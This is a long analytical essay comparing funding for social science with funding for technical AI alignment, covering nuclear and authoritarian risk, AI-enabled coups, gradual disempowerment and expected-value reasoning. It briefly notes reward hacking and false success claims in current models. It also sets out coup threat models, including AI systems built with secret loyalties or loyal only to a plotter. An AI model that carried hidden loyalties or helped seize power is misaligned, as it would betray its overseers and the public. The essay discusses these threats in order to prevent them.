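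Thorstad shows that the leading arguments for AI catastrophe fail to establish it, but he doesn't show that it is very unlikely. He is right that weaker arguments for existential risk make work on poverty or global health relatively more attractive. A funder who gave AI catastrophe a one in ten chance because of these arguments should lower it after reading him, but could reasonably raise it again after reading METR.

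### How far "speculative" still fits

In 2014 nearly all this research could fairly be called speculative, and Soares and Fallenstein accepted that their own work might prove irrelevant. Work on reward hacking and false claims of success is no longer speculative, because these faults occur in current models and researchers can find out within days whether a fix reduces them on a given test. That is faster than economists could measure the effects of safety committees or rice reforms.

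The word still applies to the claim that such a fix will work on systems far more capable than people, and to any estimate of how much a given project reduces the chance of extinction. Chen and colleagues' methods still worked on somewhat larger models, but a superhuman system might be able to outwit its testers.

A cautious funder could support technical work and count only its benefits to people who use AI now. But even without outside money, companies would fix many of the faults their customers notice. Outside money is likely to make the most difference to work that companies have less to gain from, and much of that work is still speculative.

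## What the risks of nuclear war and authoritarian government change

Speculative work on AI tends to produce benefits late, and a nuclear war or a hostile government might end it before then. This seems like a reason to prefer research with quicker benefits. Both dangers also come from governments, so people who want to study governments first can argue that their research might prevent a catastrophe.

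### Losing a benefit before it arrives

Suppose that every year there is the same chance, *p*, of a catastrophe that ends a research programme and everything it would have led to. A benefit due in *T* years then keeps this share of its value:

*Share kept = (1 − p)ᵀ*

If the risk is 1% a year, a benefit due in 20 years keeps about 82% of its value, and at 0.5% it keeps about 90%. A benefit due in two years keeps at least 98% at either rate, so the risk favours quick results only slightly. At 1%, a project that delivers results in 20 years is better than one that delivers them in two if it would otherwise be worth about 20% more. If it would otherwise be worth twice as much, the risk would have to exceed about 3.8% a year to make the quicker project better.

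Most estimates of the chance of nuclear war are far below that. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, professional forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, after Russia invaded Ukraine that February. Even if the risk were that high every year, a benefit 20 years away would keep about 93% of its value. A nuclear war also wouldn't necessarily end the programme. If India and Pakistan fought one, alignment researchers in London could probably carry on, and people elsewhere could still use whatever they had published.

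The same calculation also reduces the later benefits of social science. At 1% a year, advice on a constitution that a country may adopt in forty years keeps 67% of its value, while an alignment result that developers need in three years keeps 97%.

War might also delay AI. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed nuclear experts, whose median estimate was a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war there would slow both AI development and safety research. If it delayed advanced AI by ten years and alignment research by five, alignment researchers would gain five years. But governments at war might rush untested AI systems into their armed forces.

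An authoritarian takeover would interrupt research more selectively than a nuclear war would. A dictator would have good reason to let engineers keep making AI systems obedient, but little reason to let economists measure how much his officials steal. A takeover would therefore probably disrupt research on government more than technical work, though the dictator might use the technical results in ways the researchers would regret.

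### How likely nuclear war is, and how bad

Estimates of nuclear risk are easy to misuse because they refer to very different outcomes. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated a chance of about one in 1,000 that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. The estimate was his personal judgement and covered permanent collapse as well as extinction.

Larger surveys have followed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people predicted various disasters, argued about them in teams and then revised their forecasts. About half were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events over shorter periods. Williams and colleagues later surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. These are the median answers from the two projects, the first of which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts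 tell us about nuclear risk* describes:

| Survey | Outcome caused by nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people are left, by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| 2024 survey | At least 10 million people die, before 2045 | 1% | 5% |

The tournament had only 13 nuclear experts, so the experts' answers in the first two rows are less reliable than those in the third. But both groups thought that even a war that killed a tenth of humanity would very probably leave survivors. Scouras (2019) goes further in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, saying that it is careless to call nuclear war an existential risk.

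The two groups in the tournament differed by a factor of two on the chance of catastrophe and by a factor of more than seven on the chance of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Nobody has been able to test the models of nuclear winter. Researchers can study soot from volcanoes, but it may be a poor guide to soot from cities. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

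Eighty years without a nuclear war are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Some of the forecasters used the statistical "rule of three": if something has not happened in *n* years, the highest yearly chance that fits the record reasonably well is about 3/*n*. By 2022 there had been 77 years without a catastrophe as the tournament defined it, which gives an upper limit of 3.9% a year. So the record alone can't rule out a risk high enough to put the two-year project ahead of one worth twice as much. Forecasters give lower figures because they also consider what leaders want, how deterrence works and how past crises ended.

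The distinction between catastrophe and extinction matters a great deal for setting priorities. With a world population of about eight billion, the superforecasters' 4% chance of losing more than a tenth of humanity amounts to at least 32 million expected deaths, while their 0.074% chance of near-extinction amounts to about six million. A funder who cares mainly about people alive today should therefore worry most about wars that humanity would survive, and may find research on preventing them very attractive. A funder who cares mainly about future generations has less reason to focus on such wars, unless they would do permanent damage.

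### Why the experts don't converge

More discussion doesn't seem to settle these questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either side's mind. The results so far don't show which side to believe either. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well on them. Even if one group had clearly done better, it might not have been any better at predicting the year 2100.

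People disagree even more about particular crises. In 2024, researchers for the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gave 36 experts imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. The experts estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate from one step to the next:

1. Another 100 people die.
2. America's adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
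4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary strikes an American state.

Participants' estimates of the probability that one crisis involving China would end in all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, all-out nuclear war would occur after about eleven seconds by one participant's estimates and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

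The estimates differ partly because small differences at each step multiply. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets one in 100,000 for all of them together. Someone who gives each step 1% gets one in ten billion, which is 100,000 times less. The participants also disagreed about whether escalation would happen one step at a time or in a jump. Their estimates are for what happens after a crisis has begun, so they can't be compared directly with the surveys' estimates for a whole century.

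The most recent evidence shows how worried people are more than how likely nuclear war is. For its 2026 Global Risk Report, the United Nations collected about 1,300 responses from people in government, business, universities and elsewhere. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reports that 76% expected a significant share of humanity to feel the effects of a large-scale war within seven years. That figure is the share of respondents, not their estimate of the chance of nuclear war. In a lecture the same month, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026), Bunn listed the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan among recent dangerous episodes and warned that even a yearly chance of one in 1,000 adds up. It comes to nearly 10% over a century, but only 2% over the 20 years that a late research benefit might take to arrive.

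### Dictatorships that don't end

Authoritarian government already harms billions of people, but it is an existential risk only if it causes lock-in, where a regime becomes so stable that later generations cannot change it. Published figures measure the present harm much better than the chance of lock-in.

The best-known figures come from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of features of democracy. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. They estimate that 74% of people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Over the same period, the number of countries becoming more autocratic rose from 12 to 44, while the number becoming more democratic fell from 27 to 18.

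Democracy has declined to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, and to its 1978 level if every person does. A few populous countries account for much of the difference. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion to 2.2 billion between 2016 and 2025, and 1.4 billion of those who lost them live in India. If V-Dem's experts have judged India too harshly, the fall would be much smaller.

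Nord and colleagues estimate that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed. The chance is lower for a dictatorship chosen at random, because many never begin. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that autocracy today is usually permanent.

In his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan asked what would have to change for totalitarian rule, which tries to control nearly every part of people's lives, to become permanent. Some totalitarian regimes fell in war. Others softened after a leader died, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China did after Mao, partly because the new leaders could see that freer countries were doing better. Caplan thought that technology might solve the problem of succession, for instance by extending a leader's life or helping the regime choose loyal successors. A world government would also leave no freer countries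 for new leaders to compare with their own.

Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years, and then last for a thousand or more, at 5%, or about 0.5% a century if spread evenly. His estimate fell to 0.1% over the whole thousand years if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. These are guesses, as Ord's are, but the large gap between them shows that Caplan feared a single government with no rivals much more than many bad governments.

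North Korea shows that a dictatorship can survive two changes of leader with a far richer and freer country next door, so Caplan may have put too much weight on succession and comparison with other countries as threats to such regimes. It also shows that he was right to take lasting totalitarian rule seriously. But North Korea's survival and V-Dem's count of 44 countries are weak evidence about the chance of a permanent world regime. A political scientist who wants to reduce that chance would have to study how regimes lose the ability to change, which is a much narrower subject than bad government.

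### Has research made either danger smaller?

There is little evidence that research on governments is a good way to reduce the risks of nuclear war and authoritarian government, even if governments are the source of both.

Perhaps the best example of social-science research that plausibly made the world safer is a 1958 RAND study of accidental and unauthorised nuclear explosions. RAND was a research organisation that advised the American Air Force, and the study's lead author, Fred Iklé, was a sociologist. Among other safeguards, the study suggested putting coded locks on weapons, which the United States began doing in the 1960s. But engineers at the weapons laboratories were also working on locks, so the government might well have adopted them anyway, and nobody can tell how many explosions the locks prevented.

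Williams and colleagues asked respondents how much each of six policies would reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Respondents thought the most effective would be a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought it would cut the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster 15%. The experts thought all six policies together would halve the risk. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which summarises this work, adds that respondents thought it mattered less to promise never to use nuclear weapons first or to end the American president's sole authority to launch them, two much-discussed reforms.

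The answers allow a rough estimate of what money might buy. The experts thought that $500 million spent on getting the network adopted would raise its chances from 15% to 25%. If it cut a 5% risk by a quarter, the spending would reduce the chance of catastrophe by this much:

*0.10 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.00125*

Multiplying that by 10 million deaths gives 12,500 lives saved, at $40,000 each. With the superforecasters' answers, the same calculation gives 1,200 lives at about $420,000 each. If the war killed 100 million people, both costs per life would be a tenth as high.

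These numbers are enough to show that the idea deserves attention, but they are people's beliefs rather than measurements. The calculation also multiplies medians from separate questions, so its result may not match any one respondent's view. And the money would go towards a known policy, whereas a funder of new research would first need researchers to find something better.

Finding something better may be difficult. The Carnegie Endowment's researchers worked out, for each participant, the step where a small reduction in risk would do most to prevent an all-out war. On average these were the later steps, especially those after someone had already used a nuclear weapon. At two of the workshops, the researchers asked participants for one practical way to make their most important step less likely. Participants often struggled to name any, and many fell back on what they would probably have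 recommended before the exercise. The researchers saw more promise in discouraging early nuclear alerts, since there have been real alerts to study.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a measure would help or do harm, and Scouras gives smaller nuclear arsenals as an example. Fewer weapons might make a war less deadly, but a country with few weapons might also use them sooner for fear of losing them all in a surprise attack. No one can settle this with a trial that assigns smaller arsenals to half of the nuclear powers and compares the results.

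Research on authoritarian government has more cases to work with, because political scientists can compare dozens of countries that became less democratic and ask why some recovered. V-Dem has made democratic decline much easier to see, but the number of countries in decline has more than tripled while its experts have been tracking it. Nobody can tell whether the number would have risen further without such research.

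The good record of trials, audits and auctions is weak evidence that social science protects people from catastrophe. A funder can support work on nuclear crises because the stakes are high and some of the policies look sensible, but should judge that work by its own evidence, not by what economists achieved in Indian weaving firms. Technical AI researchers can't show that they have reduced the chance of extinction either.

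### AI in a nuclear crisis

AI may increase the risks of both nuclear war and authoritarian government, which makes research on governments harder to separate from research on AI. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Slovic and Lin argue that existing AI systems could already help start a nuclear war. Officials in a crisis have little time and make predictable errors of judgement. AI systems could reinforce those errors, speed up the exchange of threats and overwhelm officials with information.

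If they are right, waiting for advanced AI before studying the problem would be dangerous, and technical work on controlling such systems would miss much of it. An AI system could do exactly what a general asked and still leave the president three minutes to decide instead of ten. Psychologists and others who study how people make decisions under pressure are well suited to research this, and they can run experiments now. They could give two groups of officials the same simulated crisis, one with an AI adviser and one without, and see which group escalates more often. The experiment might also show that AI advice helps, for example by catching a false alarm that tired officers had missed.

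### Coups with fewer people

Someone who wants to seize power illegally usually needs help from many people, including soldiers, police and civil servants, and any of them might refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle. They describe three ways a small group might do it:

- The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that person.
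- Someone who helps to build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, which would remain after other people began to rely on it.
- A few officials or executives could get exclusive access to systems with superhuman ability in strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

A forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, considers a case in which armies have come to depend on autonomous weapons. A group with good enough hackers could then disable some of those weapons and take over others. It might not have to defeat the whole army, since coup plotters have often succeeded with small forces and good timing.

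The most serious objection is that rival companies, other governments and loyal parts of the same government would also have capable AI systems, and could use them to detect or resist a plot. Armies are also slow to replace soldiers with machines, as Narayanan and Kapoor would probably point out, and the remaining soldiers can refuse orders. This makes a coup by an AI workforce loyal to the plotters unlikely while people still do most of the work of government.

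The objection is less convincing when applied to secret loyalties. If the rivals and the government all bought systems from the same company, the systems meant to uncover the plot could be part of it. The objection also depends on several groups having AI of similar ability, so a company whose unreleased system was far ahead could weaken it. Davidson and colleagues' main remedies are meant to preserve the conditions the objection depends on. AI companies would share advanced systems with several parties and check them for secret loyalties, and governments would buy systems for critical work from several independent suppliers.

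Technical alignment research could make a coup easier, because an AI system that reliably does what its user intends will also do so for a user who intends a coup. Plotters can trust their own systems only if alignment succeeds. Better alignment would then reduce the risk of losing control to AI but increase the risk of losing control to whoever owns it. This doesn't justify leaving AI systems unreliable, but it makes research on preventing coups more valuable as alignment improves.

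Some of that research is technical. For instance, one team could train a model to secretly favour a certain politician, and another could try to discover which one. Lawyers and political scientists could work on other questions, such as who should be able to give orders to a government's AI systems and who should be able to cancel those orders. A funder could pay for both kinds of research before anyone decides whether social science or alignment should come first.

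### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could permanently lose control even if no person or machine tries to take it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over this work, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want.

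Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxing wages. It has an interest in healthy, educated citizens, and a general strike would seriously threaten it. If AI companies later provide nearly all the revenue, the government can ignore a strike but not the companies. The companies can use their money to influence elections and the news, which makes it harder for voters to object. Each change might look reasonable to the people who made it. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible, because people would have little left to bargain with by the time they wanted to stop it.

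One obvious reply is that people would still have votes, property and their own AI systems. If those systems did what their users wanted, they could warn people about what was happening and help them stop it. Pensioners and children do little paid work, but most democracies don't take away their rights. Critics can therefore fairly ask why billions of people with capable, obedient AI advisers would let themselves lose influence.

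Kulveit and colleagues can answer that the most powerful AI systems would work for companies and governments and pursue their goals. Voters might know exactly what was going wrong and still be unable to change it, as often happens to citizens of a corrupt oil state. A country that kept people in important jobs could also fall behind competitors that did not. Pensioners have relatives, former colleagues and a government that still needs workers, so their position may not show how a government would treat a whole population it didn't need.

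The mechanism is plausible, but the claim that the loss would be permanent is much less certain. It depends on nearly everyone becoming economically unnecessary, existing laws and rights not surviving this, and people failing to act while they still have influence. Reliable AI systems would help people act, so technical alignment research reduces this risk somewhat, but it can't determine whose instructions the systems should follow.

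Researchers can study part of the question now by looking at oil states. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and is still among the most democratic countries in V-Dem's ratings, although oil revenue could have made its government less dependent on its citizens. Saudi Arabia is among the least democratic. Economists and political scientists could look for rules that help citizens keep control of a government that has another source of income, then ask which of those rules a country could adopt before AI provides that income. The comparison is imperfect because Norway still needs its workers, but the research would be useful to people in oil-rich countries even if advanced AI took decades to arrive.

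## How to weigh a demonstrated benefit against an uncertain larger one

Research on oil states might be worth paying for whatever happens with AI, but most grants force a choice. Suppose a funder has to spend a sum of money on either social science or technical work on AI, and counts only people who are alive now. These numbers are invented, except for the size of the world's population:

- If she spends the money on social science, it saves 2,000 lives.
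- There is a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe kills all eight billion people. If she spends the money on technical work, it cuts that chance by a fraction *f* of itself.

A 5% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so:

*Lives saved by technical work = f × 400 million*

The two options are equally good when *f* is 5 in a million, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4.999975%. Nobody could measure a change that small. Suppose the funder therefore considers five values of *f* equally likely:

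| Fraction of the risk removed | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 in a million | 400 |
| 1 in 10 million | 40 |
| 1 in 100 million | 4 |

In the median case, technical work saves 400 lives, a fifth as many as social science, and it does worse than social science in three cases out of five. But on average it saves about 8,900 lives, more than four times as many as social science. If the funder drops the top value, that average falls to about 1,100, which is fewer than social science saves.

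Technical work can come out ahead even if she thinks the top value is unlikely. If the other four values remain equally likely, a chance of about 2.3% for the top value is enough to raise the average to 2,000. Her decision could therefore depend on whether she gives that value a chance of 1% or 5%. Researchers can test whether a method makes a current model cheat less, but they can't test which of those chances is right, because they can't observe the century both with and without her grant.

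### What the fraction means in money

Converting *f* into a price makes it easier to think about. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a 2021 GiveWell estimate that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. Research that saved lives at the same price would save 2,000 for $6 million. If $6 million instead removed one ten-thousandth of the risk from AI, and every later dollar did as much as the first, removing all of the risk would cost $60 billion. If *f* were one in 100 million, it would cost $600 trillion, about five years of the world's output. At the break-even value of *f*, it would cost $1.2 trillion. These are not realistic budgets, because later dollars would probably do less than the first ones, but they give people concrete figures to debate.

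Tarsney also collects estimates of how much $1 million could reduce the risk of human extinction from any cause. For the lowest, he calculates that the money would hire about two trillionths of humanity's labour over the next thousand years, and in effect assumes that all of that labour could lower the risk by one percentage point. The highest comes from a 2017 estimate that $100 billion could lower the risk by one point. Counting only people alive now, $6 million would save an expected thousandth of a life or so on the lowest estimate and 4,800 lives on the highest. Tarsney deliberately made the low estimate unfavourable to work on preventing extinction, and he warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously.

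Saving the 2,000 lives is also less certain than it looks. If a new study had about a 50% chance of being right, as in SCORE, and a 27% chance of being used, as with the American cities' nudges, it would save 2,000 lives on average only if it saved about 15,000 when it was both right and used.

### Taking the average at face value

Someone who maximises expected value uses the average of 8,900 and funds the technical work. She accepts that the money will probably do less good there than it would have done in social science, because the unlikely success would be large enough to make up for it.

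The usual objection to choosing by expected value is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. However unlikely he is to carry out the threat, he can always name a number of victims large enough to make paying seem worthwhile, and a rule that requires you to pay him must be flawed.

A defender of expected value can answer that the AI case is much more ordinary. At the top value, the grant has only a one in 200,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, but people wear seat belts on trips with a much smaller chance of a fatal crash. The number of lives at stake is also fixed at eight billion, so nobody can inflate it to win the argument.

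A better reason for doubt is that this gamble may not average out. A foundation that makes hundreds of unrelated bets can expect the successes to make up for the failures. But most grants for technical work on AI will fail together if methods developed on today's models turn out to be useless on much more capable ones. This makes no difference to someone who cares only about the average outcome, but it removes the reassurance that a large budget usually provides.

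### Discounting shaky estimates

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, thinks averages built on guesses are usually too high. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant. The rating site BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, each at the site's average score of 3.66. The same method would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70.

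Karnofsky suggests treating charitable projects similarly. A funder starts with a prior, meaning what she would expect of such a project before seeing any estimate for it. She then averages the prior and the estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

*Adjusted value = (prior/P² + estimate/E²) ÷ (1/P² + 1/E²)*

*P* is the standard deviation of the prior, roughly how far projects tend to be from the typical one, and *E* is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. Suppose the funder expects a project of this cost to save 500 lives, with *P* at 1,000. If the estimate of 2,000 lives for social science has an *E* of 500, the adjusted value is 1,700. The five values of *f* have a standard deviation of about 15,600 lives. If she uses this as *E* for the technical work estimate of 8,900, the adjusted value is only about 530, and nearly all of that comes from the prior.

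Under this rule, a larger claim can count for less. If the prior is zero with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates a benefit of *X* with an error of *X*, the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). This is about 0.1 when *X* is 10 and about 0.01 when *X* is 100, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Karnofsky adds that rewarding wild guesses discourages people from investigating anything. If guesses were taken at face value, a passer-by who guessed that the price of her suit could save two lives through medical research would have to let a child drown rather than ruin the suit.

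Ord replied in the comments that he agreed estimates should be adjusted, but that this is simply how to calculate expected value correctly. He also objected that the bell-shaped curves behind the formula do not suit some cases, including Pascal's mugging. If the funder's five values of *f* already account for how projects usually turn out, adjusting them again counts the prior twice. And a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives practically rules out a project that saves 40,000, whatever the evidence.

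The funder could instead apply the formula to orders of magnitude, so that ten times the prior is as likely as a tenth of it. Suppose the typical project saves 100 lives, and she replaces the five values of *f* with a smooth curve of the same median and spread. If 95% of projects save between 1 and 10,000 lives, the estimate for technical work is about 930 lives. If they save between 0.1 and 100,000, it is about 3,450, which is higher than the estimate for social science. The argument is then about how much projects differ in the good they do, rather than about *f*. Researchers can at least study that, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) lists it among the questions economists have neglected.

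Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote out the mathematics for the 2011 post. He argued in the comments that expected value is a reasonable goal, but that people who try to calculate it explicitly often do worse than those who rely on experience and rough rules. He thought the best way at that time to reduce future threats was to help make the world "politically, economically, and socially healthy". This is close to the case for putting social science first, but his reason was that most of the dangers were distant and poorly understood. He wrote that countering a danger would seem a really good bet if people understood it well enough to do so. Technical work on AI meets that condition more easily now than it did in 2011, at least for faults that researchers can observe.

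### Disliking unknown odds

Suppose one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to pick. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* defends a related instinct, that people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action, even if they would assign the same probability either way.

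A funder who is strongly averse to ambiguity might judge each option by its lowest plausible value, which is 4 lives saved for technical work and 2,000 for social science. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Under that rule, the funder would choose social science only if the worst case gets more than 95% of the weight, which would still require a very strong aversion to ambiguity.

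The effect of her caution also depends on what she fears. Suppose *f* is one in a million and she can't say whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 50%. If she is afraid of wasting her money, her worst case is 0.1%, because technical work would then save only 8 lives. Her worst case is 50% if she is afraid for the world, and technical work would then save 4,000 lives, twice as many as social science. Someone who wants to help other people should probably worry more about what happens to them than about whether her own grant succeeds, so ambiguity aversion is a weaker argument for social science than it first seems.

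### Not knowing the long-run effects

The philosopher Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), considers a doubt that affects both options. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. This changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and so changes everything those children go on to do. The unforeseen effects will almost certainly be larger than the help. Greaves thinks this does not matter for decisions, because for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The stories cancel out in expectation. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the distinction between these cases and the harder ones.)

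The harder cases are those where there are real reasons to expect large effects in both directions, and the reasons aren't symmetrical. Greaves gives the example of bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Outside money for health care might also lead citizens to demand less from their own governments. Such effects could be larger than the benefit to the children, and charity evaluators leave them out of their calculations.

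Greaves includes large government decisions, such as whether to raise taxes for education, so research on government has the same problem. Economists can measure what an audit does to corruption over a few years, but not what a more effective state will do with its power fifty years later. The 2,000 lives in the illustration are only the measured part of the effect.

One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the funder gives the top value of *f* a chance of between 1% and 10%, social science has the higher expected value below 2.3%, and technical work has the higher expected value above it. A permissive rule allows her to choose either, since neither is better for every probability in her range. A strict rule allows neither, since each is worse for some probability in the range. Greaves thinks the most promising account is that it is indeterminate which choice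 is permissible, which might explain why such decisions feel uncomfortable. None of these rules favours social science because its benefits are better measured.

A sceptic can reply that a rational person should settle on one probability and act on it. Greaves accepts that this may be correct. She also points out that people face the same kind of uncertainty when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most are not paralysed by it.

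### Would faster growth make AI more dangerous?

Successful social science could increase AI risk in the long run by speeding up economic growth. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky argues that faster growth might make friendly AI (FAI) less likely. He thought that making AI friendly would require step-by-step research that extra people can't speed up much. People could build unfriendly AI by combining many separate pieces and using more computing power, and extra money helps a great deal with both. Faster growth would therefore speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI.

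Yudkowsky accepted that a richer world would have more money and more geniuses for safety work, but argued that the rest of AI would also have more of both and could make better use of them. He was asking whether a good person should help growth along when she had the chance. He did not suggest slowing growth deliberately, which he thought would have very little effect and could be risky.

Commenters objected that the effect depends on where the growth comes from. A cold war between America and China would slow the economy but speed up research on military technology, probably including AI. Peaceful growth might be much safer. The Global Priorities Institute raises the possibility that people who already have plenty will care less about getting richer and more about staying alive, so a richer world may spend more on preventing catastrophes. Yudkowsky's argument is also weaker now that safety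 researchers experiment on real models, which takes money and computers as well as insight.

A single reform could affect AI enough to matter. Suppose a reform raises the world's output by one part in a million, a little over $100 million a year, and AI progress speeds up in proportion. Advanced AI that would have arrived in ten years then arrives about five minutes sooner. If each lost year of preparation adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, losing those five minutes causes 800 deaths in expectation, two fifths of the number of lives the research saved. If growth instead makes the world safer by the same amount, the research saves another 800 lives in expectation.

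These figures are no more reliable than the values of *f*. A reform in Punjab or Vietnam may not speed up AI at all, because a few rich companies do most of the work on it. It would be wrong to subtract 800 from every estimate in economics, or to treat the long-run effect of social science on AI as zero just because it is small.

### Counting future generations

The funder might also count people not yet born. Longtermists expect this to decide the choice in favor of the uncertain larger benefit, since humanity could last for millions of years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that it is a much weaker reason for that choice if the future is as dangerous as many longtermists believe.

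His simplest model gives every century the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If people survive this century, they can expect 1/*r* centuries in all, including this one. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so the benefit is:

*f × r × v/r = f × v*

Cutting this century's existential risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival more, but the expected future is shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century.

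In the illustration, suppose AI accounts for 5 points of a total risk of 20% a century. Survivors can then expect five centuries. If each century counts as eight billion lives, the median case for technical work rises only fivefold, from 400 lives to 2,000, which equals the figure for social science. Thorstad finds that reducing risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable, but not much more while the risk stays high. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 times as much as the present century.

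Longtermists can escape this result if the present is a "time of perils", after which the risk falls and stays low. If it fell to 0.1% after this century, survivors could expect about 1,000 centuries, and the median case would be worth 400,000 lives. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall is poor, but even a one in ten chance that it happens would make the median case worth about 42,000 lives on average. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* similarly complains that academic critics of longtermism don't take enough account of uncertainty about which model is right.

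Tarsney considers the chance that some later event will undo whatever good a person does for the far future. In a model where people eventually settle other stars, and with mostly cautious assumptions, work to prevent extinction has a higher expected value than vitamin A supplements only if the yearly chance of such an event is below about one in 7,400. Once he allows for uncertainty about the numbers, expected value favours the far future quite robustly, though on some plausible views only because of minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Someone who refuses to act on those probabilities can still use the calculation that counts only people alive now, where the stakes are smaller and the options are closer in value.

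### How soon, and how likely?

Forecasts of advanced AI affect both options, and Kokotajlo's median of 2028 and Ord's of 2038 can lead to very different results.

Suppose a social-science project takes three years and leads to a reform that saves 200 lives a year for ten years. If advanced AI changed government enough to make the reform irrelevant at the end of 2028, it would save no lives. If that happened at the end of 2038, it would have saved about 1,800. This is the worst case for social science, since ministries change slowly and an honest ministry may be even more useful after advanced AI arrives. Some benefits also come much sooner, as when the Indian weaving firms became more productive within a year.

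If advanced AI arrives early, technical work can suffer just as badly. A method that takes four years to develop has an *f* of zero if developers need it in two. Forecasts of early arrival therefore favour quick projects in both fields.

The chance of catastrophe is easier to find estimates for than *f*, though not much easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten. If each figure replaces the 5% in the illustration, the break-even value of *f* changes as follows:

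| Chance of catastrophe | Break-even fraction |
|---|---|
| 0.38% | 66 in a million |
| 3% | 8 in a million |
| 5% | 5 in a million |
| 10% | 2.5 in a million |

The estimates don't fit the illustration perfectly, because many people alive now will have died of other causes before 2100 and Ord's figure includes catastrophes that leave survivors. But the highest estimate is only about 26 times the lowest, while the largest value of *f* is 10,000 times the smallest, so disagreement about the chance of doom may matter less than uncertainty about *f*.

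### Who is already doing the work

Three years ago, Aschenbrenner counted 300 technical safety researchers. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would have cost $60 million a year. Nearly three times as many people took part in SCORE alone, though most of them presumably had other jobs.

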